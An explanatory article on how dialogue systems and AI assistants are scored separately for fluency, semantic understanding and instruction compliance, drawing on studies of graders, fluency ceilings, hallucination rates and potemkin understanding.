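# Fluency, understanding and instruction compliance as separate measures of dialogue systems

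## How dialogue systems are scored, and the three qualities at issue

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The earliest well-known one, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of 1966, matched keywords and answered with stock phrases or reworded what the user had just typed. Most new systems run on large language models, and their replies usually read well. But a well-written reply can miss what the user asked, or answer the question and break a rule set by the company running the service. Researchers therefore score fluency, understanding and instruction compliance separately, and some systems do well on one and badly on another.

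### Assistants and system prompts

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then use it to produce passages one token at a time. A model with only this training will continue any text, whether a recipe, a news story or an argument. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the result as a model designed to play one participant in a conversation, the assistant.

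Before the user types anything, the developer of a service usually places text called the system prompt at the start of the conversation. It gives the assistant a role, some rules and often facts it will need. A rule set this way is a preset instruction. A safety constraint is a rule against giving certain harmful help, and it can come from the system prompt or the model's training. Instructions from the developer, the user and a retrieved web page may conflict, so developers also set an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above retrieved text. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Chain of Command, OpenAI's framework for deciding which instructions apply.

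The system prompt is part of the model's input text, and it makes some replies more likely than others. Unless the developer adds a separate check, nothing in the software compares the finished reply with the rules before the user sees it. An assistant can therefore break a preset instruction without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, and the only way to find out how often it does so is to test it.

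### The three qualities

Names for these qualities vary a good deal. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 122 studies and found authors using one word for different qualities and different words for the same quality. The definitions used from here on are these:

- Fluency: how grammatical, natural and readable a reply is, whatever it says.
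- Semantic understanding: getting the meaning of an input right, as shown by using it correctly and not only by restating it.
- Instruction compliance: doing what an instruction requires, checked against the reply or the action taken.

The definition of understanding specifies what a tester should look for and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. Its mention of actions matters because many assistants now do things as well as write. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an assistant that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. Success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

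Truth is a separate matter again. A reply may be fluent, address the right question, obey every rule and still contain a false statement.

### A pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy puts an assistant on its website. The system prompt requires it to answer in English, use at most 60 words, and send all questions about doses to the pharmacist. A customer writes, "I forgot my blood pressure tablet this morning. Should I take two tonight?" The question is about a dose but doesn't use the word, so the assistant has to work out what the customer means before it can apply the last rule properly. Here are four replies it might give.

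| Reply | Fluency | Semantic understanding | Instruction compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Please check with the pharmacist before you take an extra tablet to make up for the one you missed. You can call or come to the counter." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B. "Certainly! Two packs of your blood pressure tablets will be ready to collect this evening. Please bring your prescription." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
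| C. "No, don't take two. Leave out the tablet you missed and take the next one at your usual time." | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D. "Some medicines don't mix well. Please ask the pharmacist about doses before you take two different ones together tonight." | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In reply B, the assistant mistook the customer's question about a dose for an order. It also failed on compliance, since it gave no referral, but only because it had not recognised that the customer was asking a question. In reply C, the assistant clearly understood the question but answered it, although the system prompt told it to pass such questions on. Its compliance score would be the same even if the medical advice were excellent.

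Reply D sends the customer to the right person for the wrong reason. A reply of only "Please ask the pharmacist" would be harder to grade, because it obeys all the rules but doesn't show whether the system understood the question. A program that could produce only that sentence would pass on compliance for every question about doses. To detect this limitation, a tester would have to ask about something else, such as whether the shop opens on Sundays.

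All four replies pass on fluency, which is realistic, since raters now give almost every assistant's replies high marks for it. A reply that failed only on fluency might be "Extra tablet no taking, pharmacist you must firstly ask", which is bad English but shows a grasp of the question and follows the rules.

A single reply is weak evidence about a system. But an assistant that consistently wrote replies like C would score high on understanding and low on compliance. This would be a dissociation, in which the same system scores high on one measure and low on another. The term also covers a change, such as extra training or a reworded prompt, that moves one score and not the other. If a second assistant consistently wrote replies like D, it would score low on understanding and high on compliance, and the two assistants together would form a double dissociation.

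### Programs, people and judge models as graders

The marks in the table came from reading the replies. To score large numbers of replies, testers use a program, human raters or a judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' replies.

A program can easily check the 60-word limit, since it only has to count. Anthropic describes such graders as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but warns that they are brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. For example, a program that checked the rule about doses by searching for the word "pharmacist" would pass replies A and D. It would also pass "No need to bother the pharmacist, just take two", and it would fail a reply that sent the customer to "the person at the dispensing counter".

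Human raters can detect both of those. They are slow and expensive. They also disagree with one another, so studies commonly give each reply to several raters and take a majority vote. Even so, testers use human judgement as the standard for checking the other two methods.

A judge model receives the reply, usually with the conversation and written criteria, and returns a grade. It may score one reply alone, pick the better of two, or compare a reply with a model answer, as Braggaar and colleagues describe. Judge models handle free wording far better than keyword search does, and they cost less than human graders. However, they make errors and their grades can change from one run to the next, so Anthropic advises calibrating the models against human graders.

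Testers often use several graders on one conversation. In Anthropic's example, an assistant handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A judge model grades whether the assistant showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly, while programs check that it verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and was within the permitted amount, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. The tester then either requires a pass from every grader or adds up the grades and sets a threshold for the total. In the pharmacy example, only reply A passes if all three qualities are required. If two are enough, C and D also pass, although each fails on a quality where the other succeeds.

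### How separate scores came into use

The studies below cover systems far weaker than present ones. They are of historical interest because they show how researchers came to measure dialogue as they do.

In the mid-2010s many researchers graded chatbots by word overlap, using measures such as BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that a reply shares with a reference reply, which for chatbots was the reply a person had actually given. Overlap is a reasonable guide in translation because a sentence has a limited number of good translations, but a remark in conversation has many more good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends planning their evening, one of whom suggests a film. In the reference reply, the other friend refuses and asks for something active. A program instead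 accepts and mentions a new film about Turing, and this sensible reply scores zero.

To compare automatic measures with human judgment, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate the appropriateness of replies from 1 to 5, and dropped two whose ratings agreed too little with the rest. The volunteers rated five replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each automatic measure and the human ratings, where 1 means that both put the replies in the same order and 0 means no relation. The best word-overlap measure on Twitter, a version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs, had a correlation of 0.36. On Ubuntu its correlation was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers split the human judges into two groups, the correlation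 between the groups was about 0.95. A hundred replies per collection is a small sample, but the gap is large enough that small errors in these figures would not close it.

Liu and colleagues had their volunteers give a single mark, but noted in a footnote that people who evaluate text had often rated adequacy, fluency and informativeness separately. The study discredited the cheaper alternative, automatic scoring, and became a standard citation for relying on human judgement in dialogue research. Since people were then reading the replies anyway, they could rate more than one quality.

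Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, took this further with a family of Google dialogue models. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and "quality" was the average of the three ratings. Other ratings covered safety and groundedness. A reply was safe if it violated none of a list of safety objectives. Groundedness was the share of replies making claims about the world whose claims an authoritative source supported. The researchers had good reason to measure more than sensibleness, because a trivial program that answers questions with "I don't know" and everything else with "Ok" scores 70% on it. The three quality scores were not fully independent, however, because a reply rated not sensible automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting.

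The models ranged from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The table gives percentages for the smallest and largest models after training on text alone. It also gives them for the largest model after fine-tuning, which here means further training on human ratings and on using a search tool.

| Measure | 2 billion, text only | 137 billion, text only | 137 billion, fine-tuned |
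|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 46.5 | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 10.8 | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 45.0 | 57.9 | 73.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, greater size alone improves quality but "shows less improvements on safety and factual grounding". The figures only partly support this, since average quality rose by 4 points with size, safety by 3.2 and groundedness by 12.9. The body of the paper gives a more careful account, in which larger models became more grounded but stayed far below human level, and safety did not improve much. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected size to have little effect on safety, because training rewards only predicting the next token, in text that contains both safe and unsafe examples. Fine-tuning improved safety more than size did. The smallest model scored 93.8 on safety after fine-tuning,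 while a model almost seventy times its size scored 88.0 without it. The larger model was still more grounded, at 57.9 against 53.0.

The same study tested a precursor of the system prompt, a single opening line in which the largest model introduced itself as Mount Everest. Crowdworkers then rated whether its replies suited the role and whether they were helpful, meaning both correct and useful. Without fine-tuning, 85% of the replies suited the role and 18% were helpful. After fine-tuning, the figures were 91% and 65%. A reply could evidently suit the role without being helpful, although the unhelpful replies include factual errors as well as misunderstandings.

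Other work of the time drew finer distinctions. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) had raters mark, turn by turn, whether particular faults were present in 400 conversations with four chatbots. Fewer than 1% of replies were hard to interpret, but 15 to 20% went against common sense and about 10% ignored what the user had just said.

Researchers also began to score separately how well systems follow a developer's rules. In *Dialguide*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote rules in plain language, each describing a situation and what the reply should then contain. They trained one version of a dialogue model to use these rules and another on conversations without them, and had automatic classifiers grade the replies. Coherence, or how well a reply fits the conversation, was 91.3% with the rules and 91.1% without. The share of replies that followed the relevant rule was 88.4% with the rules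 and 34.0% without. Training with the rules therefore greatly increased compliance but barely changed coherence, and anyone who measured only coherence would have judged the two versions equal. The version trained without the rules never saw them, so its 34% was coincidence, and a compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same behaviour occurs with no instruction.

For a long time, evaluations of dialogue systems mostly measured the text that the systems produced. Braggaar and colleagues reviewed 122 studies, found in searches that ended in December 2021. The studies measured 109 different qualities, of which 31 concerned the generated text and 2 concerned understanding of the user. None of the review's six headings is about following preset instructions. Braggaar and colleagues expect fluency to matter less, and factual correctness to matter more, for systems built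 on large language models.

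## What fluency scores measure and why they no longer separate assistants

Raters and judge models now give almost every assistant close to full marks for fluency, at least in English, so a fluency score can't show which of two assistants is better. Fluency still varies when developers interfere with a model as it writes.

### Fluency, coherence, relevance and truth

Fluency concerns only the wording of a reply, though it is easy to confuse with coherence, relevance and truth. Three replies to the pharmacy customer's question about taking two tablets show the differences. "Never take two tablets at once. Take two tonight" is fluent but incoherent, because the second sentence contradicts the first. "The shop opens at nine on Saturdays" is coherent but irrelevant to the question. "Yes, a double dose of blood pressure medicine is always harmless" is coherent and relevant but false. A rater who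 kept to the definition would give all three full marks for fluency.

Studies define fluency differently. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, told raters to judge fluency by correct writing and grammar, and to mark coherence separately. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, defined fluency as linguistic quality, coherence and readability. A reply that contradicts itself could therefore lose fluency marks under the second definition while keeping full marks under the first.

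### How testers measure fluency

Perplexity, which dates from speech recognition research in the 1970s, measures how predictable a text is. A tester runs the text through a language model and records the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model might assign probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 to the words in "Take one tablet", where each word is one token. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model would have the same perplexity if it had four equally likely words to choose from at every step. For "Take tablet one", the probabilities might be 1/8, 1/125 and 1/64, which gives a perplexity of 40. Bad grammar usually makes text harder to predict, so researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of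 fluency.

A grammatical-acceptability classifier measures grammar more directly. Developers train it on sentences that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, such as the roughly 10,000 English examples in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which come from linguistics books and articles. The classifier estimates how likely a new sentence is to be acceptable. It should reject "Take tablet one". But it usually scores one sentence at a time, so a reply that repeats the same correct sentence ten times still passes.

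Counting words detects that fault. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Written twice, the sentence scores 0.3. The ratio ignores grammar, so the broken English from the pharmacy example, "Extra tablet no taking, pharmacist you must firstly ask", scores 1, the maximum. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so testers should compare only texts of similar length.

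Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge to give each reply separate grades from 0 to 4 for fluency, for following the instruction and for expressing a concept the researchers had chosen. They then combined the grades with a harmonic mean. A single low grade lowers this mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, grades of 4, 4 and 1 have an average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

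In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) scored fluency from 0 to 2 and checked their judge against their own blind ratings. The judge and the human rater gave the same fluency grade to 1,004 of 1,188 passages and differed by the full two points on only 15. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

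### How fluency scores reached their ceiling

By 2024, fluency scores already had little left to measure. Mendonça and colleagues had three members of their laboratory read 100 short dialogues from SODA, a collection written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. None of them found a fluency fault in any dialogue. Because the marks did not vary, the researchers could not calculate a correlation to show how well the raters agreed on fluency.

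They also gave the dialogues to several judge models. The judges agreed with the human verdict on fluency for 97 to 100% of the dialogues, but a program that called everything fluent would have scored 100%. The dialogues did vary in coherence, and the judges' coherence scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.12 to 0.27.

Even Mitsuku, a chatbot from before large language models, could get full marks for fluency. In one example from the same paper, one speaker mentions chatting with clients on the internet, and the other asks what kind of service they provide. Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?" GPT-4 gave this reply 5 for fluency and 2 for relevance. Replies from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 to the same question got 5 for both.

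Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, examined a sample of 100 GPT-3.5 dialogues and found problems with coherence in 14% and with common sense in 12%. The only fluency fault was a minor typo. They then had GPT-4 look for faults in 122,648 replies. It found none in 74.6%, and the most common fault was poor coherence, at 6.9%. Human raters checked a sample of 200 and judged 86% of GPT-4's verdicts correct on average.

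GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of these conversations, so they are not quite a test of an assistant talking to a person. But later work on other models supports the same conclusion. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) took five sizes of Pythia, an open model trained only to continue text, and fine-tuned them on conversations. They graded the results with UniEval, a model that uses only the reply to score naturalness. GPT-4 separately graded how well each model recognised the user's intention.

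| Pythia model | Naturalness (UniEval) | Intent recognition (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, before fine-tuning | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 410 million parameters, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 4.45 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 7.56 |

The larger fine-tuned model was almost 17 times the size of the smaller one and far better at recognising what the user wanted, but barely more natural. Another grading model, Themis, gave them very different naturalness scores, 2.91 and 4.19 out of 5. However, its naturalness scores correlated at 0.92 with its scores for keeping to the context, so it may have been grading general quality both times.

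Macocco and colleagues confirmed this most recently, finding that instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow requests) averaged close to the maximum fluency score of 2. These included models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A judge using that scale would have little room to rate a leading assistant above them.

Fluency scores are less certain to have reached a ceiling outside English. Mendonça and colleagues complained that the benchmarks they surveyed were almost entirely in English or relied on translations from it.

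### Where fluency still varies

Developers sometimes want to push a model toward a topic or style, or away from toxic language. Macocco and colleagues call this conditioning and compared several ways to do it. They prompted the model by putting an instruction before the request, such as telling it that it specialised in carrots. They fine-tuned it on 400 sentences about the target concept. They also tried three kinds of activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network while it produces text.

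The study covered four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. For each of 60 concepts, every combination of model and method produced 1,000 passages of up to 100 tokens. The requests were general, such as "Tell a story", and did not call for the concept. The judge then graded the passages for fluency, presence of the concept and compliance with the request.

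Steering could insert the concept into base models' output, but it sharply reduced both fluency and compliance with the request. One steered model produced "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Prompting and fine-tuning inserted concepts more successfully and left the text more fluent, but were worse than steering at removing toxic language.

Steering had hardly any effect on the instruction-tuned models, which stayed fluent and followed the request but did not express the concept. This result may depend on the steering setup. Xu and colleagues searched for the best steering strength before testing. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, one method raised the average score for expressing a broad personality trait from 0.45 to 3.16 out of 4.

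Their figures also suggest that steering made replies worse in other ways. With RePS, the most successful steering method on Gemma overall, the combined score was lower than the concept score in all nine test categories, whereas with prompting it was higher in all nine. Some steered replies must therefore have scored lower on fluency or on following the instruction than on the concept, but the combined score doesn't show which of the two was lower.

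Macocco and colleagues also tested whether measures that need less computation could replace the judge. They averaged the scores for each of the 48 combinations of model and method and calculated each measure's rank correlation with judged fluency. The correlation was 0.81 for the type-token ratio and 0 for perplexity.

Perplexity failed as a measure of fluency because it can be low for bad text and high for good text. The endless sentence about carrots has low perplexity because it is highly predictable. A fine-tuned model asked to describe a sound, with socks as the concept, wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". This is good English, but such text is hard to predict and tends to have high perplexity.

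The figure of 0.81 overstates how widely the type-token ratio works, because the ratio measures repetition and steered text went wrong mainly by repeating itself. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage. It also wouldn't help much in comparing ordinary assistants, which seldom get stuck on one sentence.

### Fluent wording as evidence of competence

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, warn against taking fluency as a sign of competence in language models, even though people who speak fluently about a subject often know something about it. They distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language in the world). Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation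 and working out what other people mean.

Mahowald and colleagues base part of their argument on evidence from the human brain. Some people with severe aphasia have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. In healthy people, the brain areas that process language respond little during such tasks. Mahowald and colleagues argue that since formal and functional competence depend on different brain systems in people, a model's success at one does not guarantee success at the other. They judged that the models of the time had very good formal competence but uneven functional competence.

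The usual reply is that predicting text well requires a lot of understanding. For example, a passage might end, "The pharmacist counted out fourteen tablets. At two a day, they will last one". The next word could grammatically be "day", "week" or "month". A model that reliably gives the right word a high probability, even when the numbers change, must be doing something equivalent to division. Ordinary text contains many such places, so training a model to predict it should produce functional competence as well as good grammar.

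This is a good argument about prediction, but it gives little support for using fluency to measure understanding. Researchers test prediction on text that people wrote, which includes words that are hard to predict without understanding. A fluency score covers the model's own text, which may contain no such words. Even if it does, writing "month" instead of "week" leaves the sentence just as fluent.

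Functional competence has also improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares current models on physics reasoning and scientific research workflows. GPT-3.5's dialogues already had almost no fluency faults, so a fluency score could have shown very little of this progress.

### Answering without knowing

Leading models still often answer when they don't know the fact. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics from university and industry sources. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

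Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Accuracy on the test is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its accuracy is 60% and its hallucination rate is 50%.

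Fluency scores are unlikely to reflect even large differences in how often assistants hallucinate, since a wrong answer can be as well written as an admission of ignorance. In October 2026, hallucination rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (the setting that allows the most reasoning), 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, the rates were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The test used to measure these rates doesn't grade fluency.

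A model that knows more facts does not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon answered only 48% correctly but rarely guessed at the rest.

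The hallucination rate can fall without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older set of questions, the rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate. When the company launched the test in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

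However, a low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and an accuracy of 0%.

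## Testing understanding by explanation and by use

Tests of semantic understanding measure at least three abilities. Some test matching, which means recognising that two texts have the same meaning or picking out the content of a text correctly. Others test whether a system can explain a concept, or whether it can apply the concept to a new case. The pharmacy assistant, for example, might recognise that "I skipped my morning pill, can I double up later?" means the same as the customer's question about taking two tablets. It might explain that a dose is the amount of a medicine taken at one time. It applies the concept if it treats the customer's message as a question about a dose, even though the customer never used the word.

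Only application fully demonstrates semantic understanding. Language models often fail to apply concepts they can explain well, so explanation, though easier to test, is not a reliable substitute.

### Keystone questions

Teachers make the same inference about students. A teacher cannot check how a student would judge every possible poem, so they ask what a haiku is and perhaps have the student judge one or two examples. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which such a test would be valid for a model.

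They represent a way of understanding a concept as a function, which they call an interpretation. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't:

f: X → {0, 1}

A concept has one correct interpretation, f*. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might hold. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this set is small because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

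A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that rules out every mistaken human interpretation. Formally, if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. Here is a simplified case with three texts:

| Interpretation | The definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
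| A model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If people held only the interpretations in the first two rows, the definition alone would be a keystone, since anyone who accepted it would also judge both poems correctly. The model accepts the definition but calls the 5-8-5 poem a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and the poem that the model misjudges is a potemkin. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

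Keystone questions are a valid test of models if every interpretation a model might have of a concept is one that a person might also have. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model can pass an exam written for people without understanding the subject. Its score would still predict how well it does on similar questions, but not on other tasks that use the same concepts.

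### From definitions to use

To test whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct.

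The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In classification, they judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they wrote an example that met certain constraints. In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one. For each task, the researchers calculated the potemkin rate, which is the failure rate for concepts that the model had defined correctly. Researchers also apply conditional failure rates like this one to instructions.

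| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the classification error rate, so a model that guessed on these yes-or-no questions and got half of them wrong would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models gave the wrong answer 27.5% of the time. The other two tasks have no such chance level, so 0.40 means 40%.

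In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When completing a poem whose first line ended in "out", however, it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. Models can also detect that a reply breaks a rule and still write such replies themselves.

Some of the failures may have been due to poor instruction compliance rather than poor understanding of the concepts. A generated literary example had to suit a theme, follow a rule of form and include a given word, such as "gravity". Some game theory examples had to use a different number in every cell. A reply could illustrate the concept perfectly and still fail on one of these constraints. This could help explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash misclassified only 18% of the game theory examples but failed every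 generation task in that field.

The averages also hide large differences between fields. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of psychological biases, although it did only about 11 of each. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing figure mostly reflects performance in that field.

Classification gives cleaner evidence because it imposes no extra constraints, but the quality of that evidence depends on the labels. For the psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a given bias. A model's answer could reasonably differ from some of those verdicts. In game theory, where the right answers depend much less on opinion, the models still misclassified between 9% and 27% of the examples.

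### Whether definitions are a fair keystone

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. This is a serious problem for the formal argument, because if even one person can define a concept correctly and yet misapply it, that person's interpretation belongs to F_h and the definition is not a keystone. A model that fails in the same way would then be making a mistake that people also make.

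Mancoridis and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers about the rhyme scheme as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". However, they did not give the tasks to people. They offer only a selection of mistakes that they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make. The essay's writer also regrets the lack of a human baseline, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models. (The essay puts the models' error rate in generation and editing at 20%, because it halves those figures as well as the doubled one.)

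One possible remedy is a stricter keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated tests that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then checked how the models that passed did on ten more questions. The longer tests predicted success only slightly better. This result is more useful to testers, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about people. A definition was poor evidence of understanding in these models, whether or not it is good evidence in a student.

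Models can be unreliable even at recognising a correct definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions that every tested model accepted. In another 78 cases, the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, accepted a falsified definition that at least one other model rejected. One of these definitions described a standby component as starting up when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary component. Reasoning models may accept such a definition because they have enough knowledge of the subject to fill in what is missing. In some cases, a model's reasoning mentioned the definition's possible flaw, but the model accepted it anyway.

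### Agreement with oneself

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a mistaken but stable idea of it, or it may treat the concept differently from one task to the next. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write true and false examples of each concept and then judge their own examples in a separate conversation. The judgments conflicted with the original examples in 32% of cases for GPT-4o and 1.5% for o3-mini. These rates are half the published scores, which were doubled. Reasoning models were among the most consistent.

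The essay on LessWrong suggests that this kind of test is an interesting way to quantify deep understanding, but later work gives reason for caution. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, on 491 concepts, using twelve tests in which a model produces something and then evaluates it. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when it wrote a valid example of a concept and then judged it. When it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it, it scored 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

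Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' consistency with how many medical mistakes they reproduced from a set that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. But within a given model, mistakes were no more likely on the concepts it treated most consistently. With only ten models to compare, the association could have many causes. Still, consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model that makes an error and then approves it can score perfectly on consistency.

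### Newer models

The seven models in the original experiment are well out of date. The best evidence on current models comes from *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which made questions harder to answer without requiring more knowledge. It started with Korean exam questions. For each one, GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules that the question depended on and wrote new questions that needed only those. Human annotators checked the results. Listing the facts and rules first reduced the share of draft questions that required outside knowledge from 20.4% to 1.9%.

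The new questions have two levels of difficulty. At the lower level, only one rule is relevant, but the model has to judge whether the case meets its condition. For example, if a shop refunds unopened goods, the model might have to judge whether a box with a torn seal counts as unopened. At the higher level, two or more rules compete, and the model has to decide which one governs the case. For example, the shop might also refund faulty goods even if they have been opened.

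For 30 of the exam questions, Kim and colleagues obtained new questions at both levels, which allows a comparison with the required knowledge held constant. The table gives accuracy for five of the eight models.

| Model | One rule | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| A.X K1 | 51.7% | 21.7% |

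No model did better at the higher level, and seven of the eight did worse. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the errors. When given the relevant facts, all the models except the weakest answered at least 83.3% of the one-rule questions correctly, but many errors remained on questions with competing rules.

GPT-6.1 Sol's results show that a gap between knowing and applying is not inevitable, at least on questions like these. But Claude's drop comes from only a few questions, and the selection of questions may have affected the ranking, because the researchers kept only those that a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, had answered wrongly. A larger OpenAI model wrote the questions, which might have made them easier for GPT-6.1 Sol.

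A gap between stating and using a rule also appears outside multiple-choice tests. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work out the physical laws of an invented world and then rewrite them in a form they could use. Claude Opus 4.7 stated the laws correctly in all five trials, but in two of them it dropped or distorted a law in the rewrite. GPT-5.5 passed two of five trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one, but they mostly failed at other stages. Five trials per model are too few to rank them.

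Explanation is not always easier than use. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests models on stories about what people know and believe. It compares direct questions about a character's state of mind with applied questions, which require the model to use that information, for instance to predict what the character will do. On one set of stories, models did much better on the direct questions. On another, their scores on the direct questions ranged from 8.5 percentage points higher to 0.8 points lower. On a third, a Qwen model scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions. The researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy by giving the models help in the prompt or further training.

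*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that explaining, performing and spotting errors may depend on separate mechanisms inside a model. For example, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the one it used.

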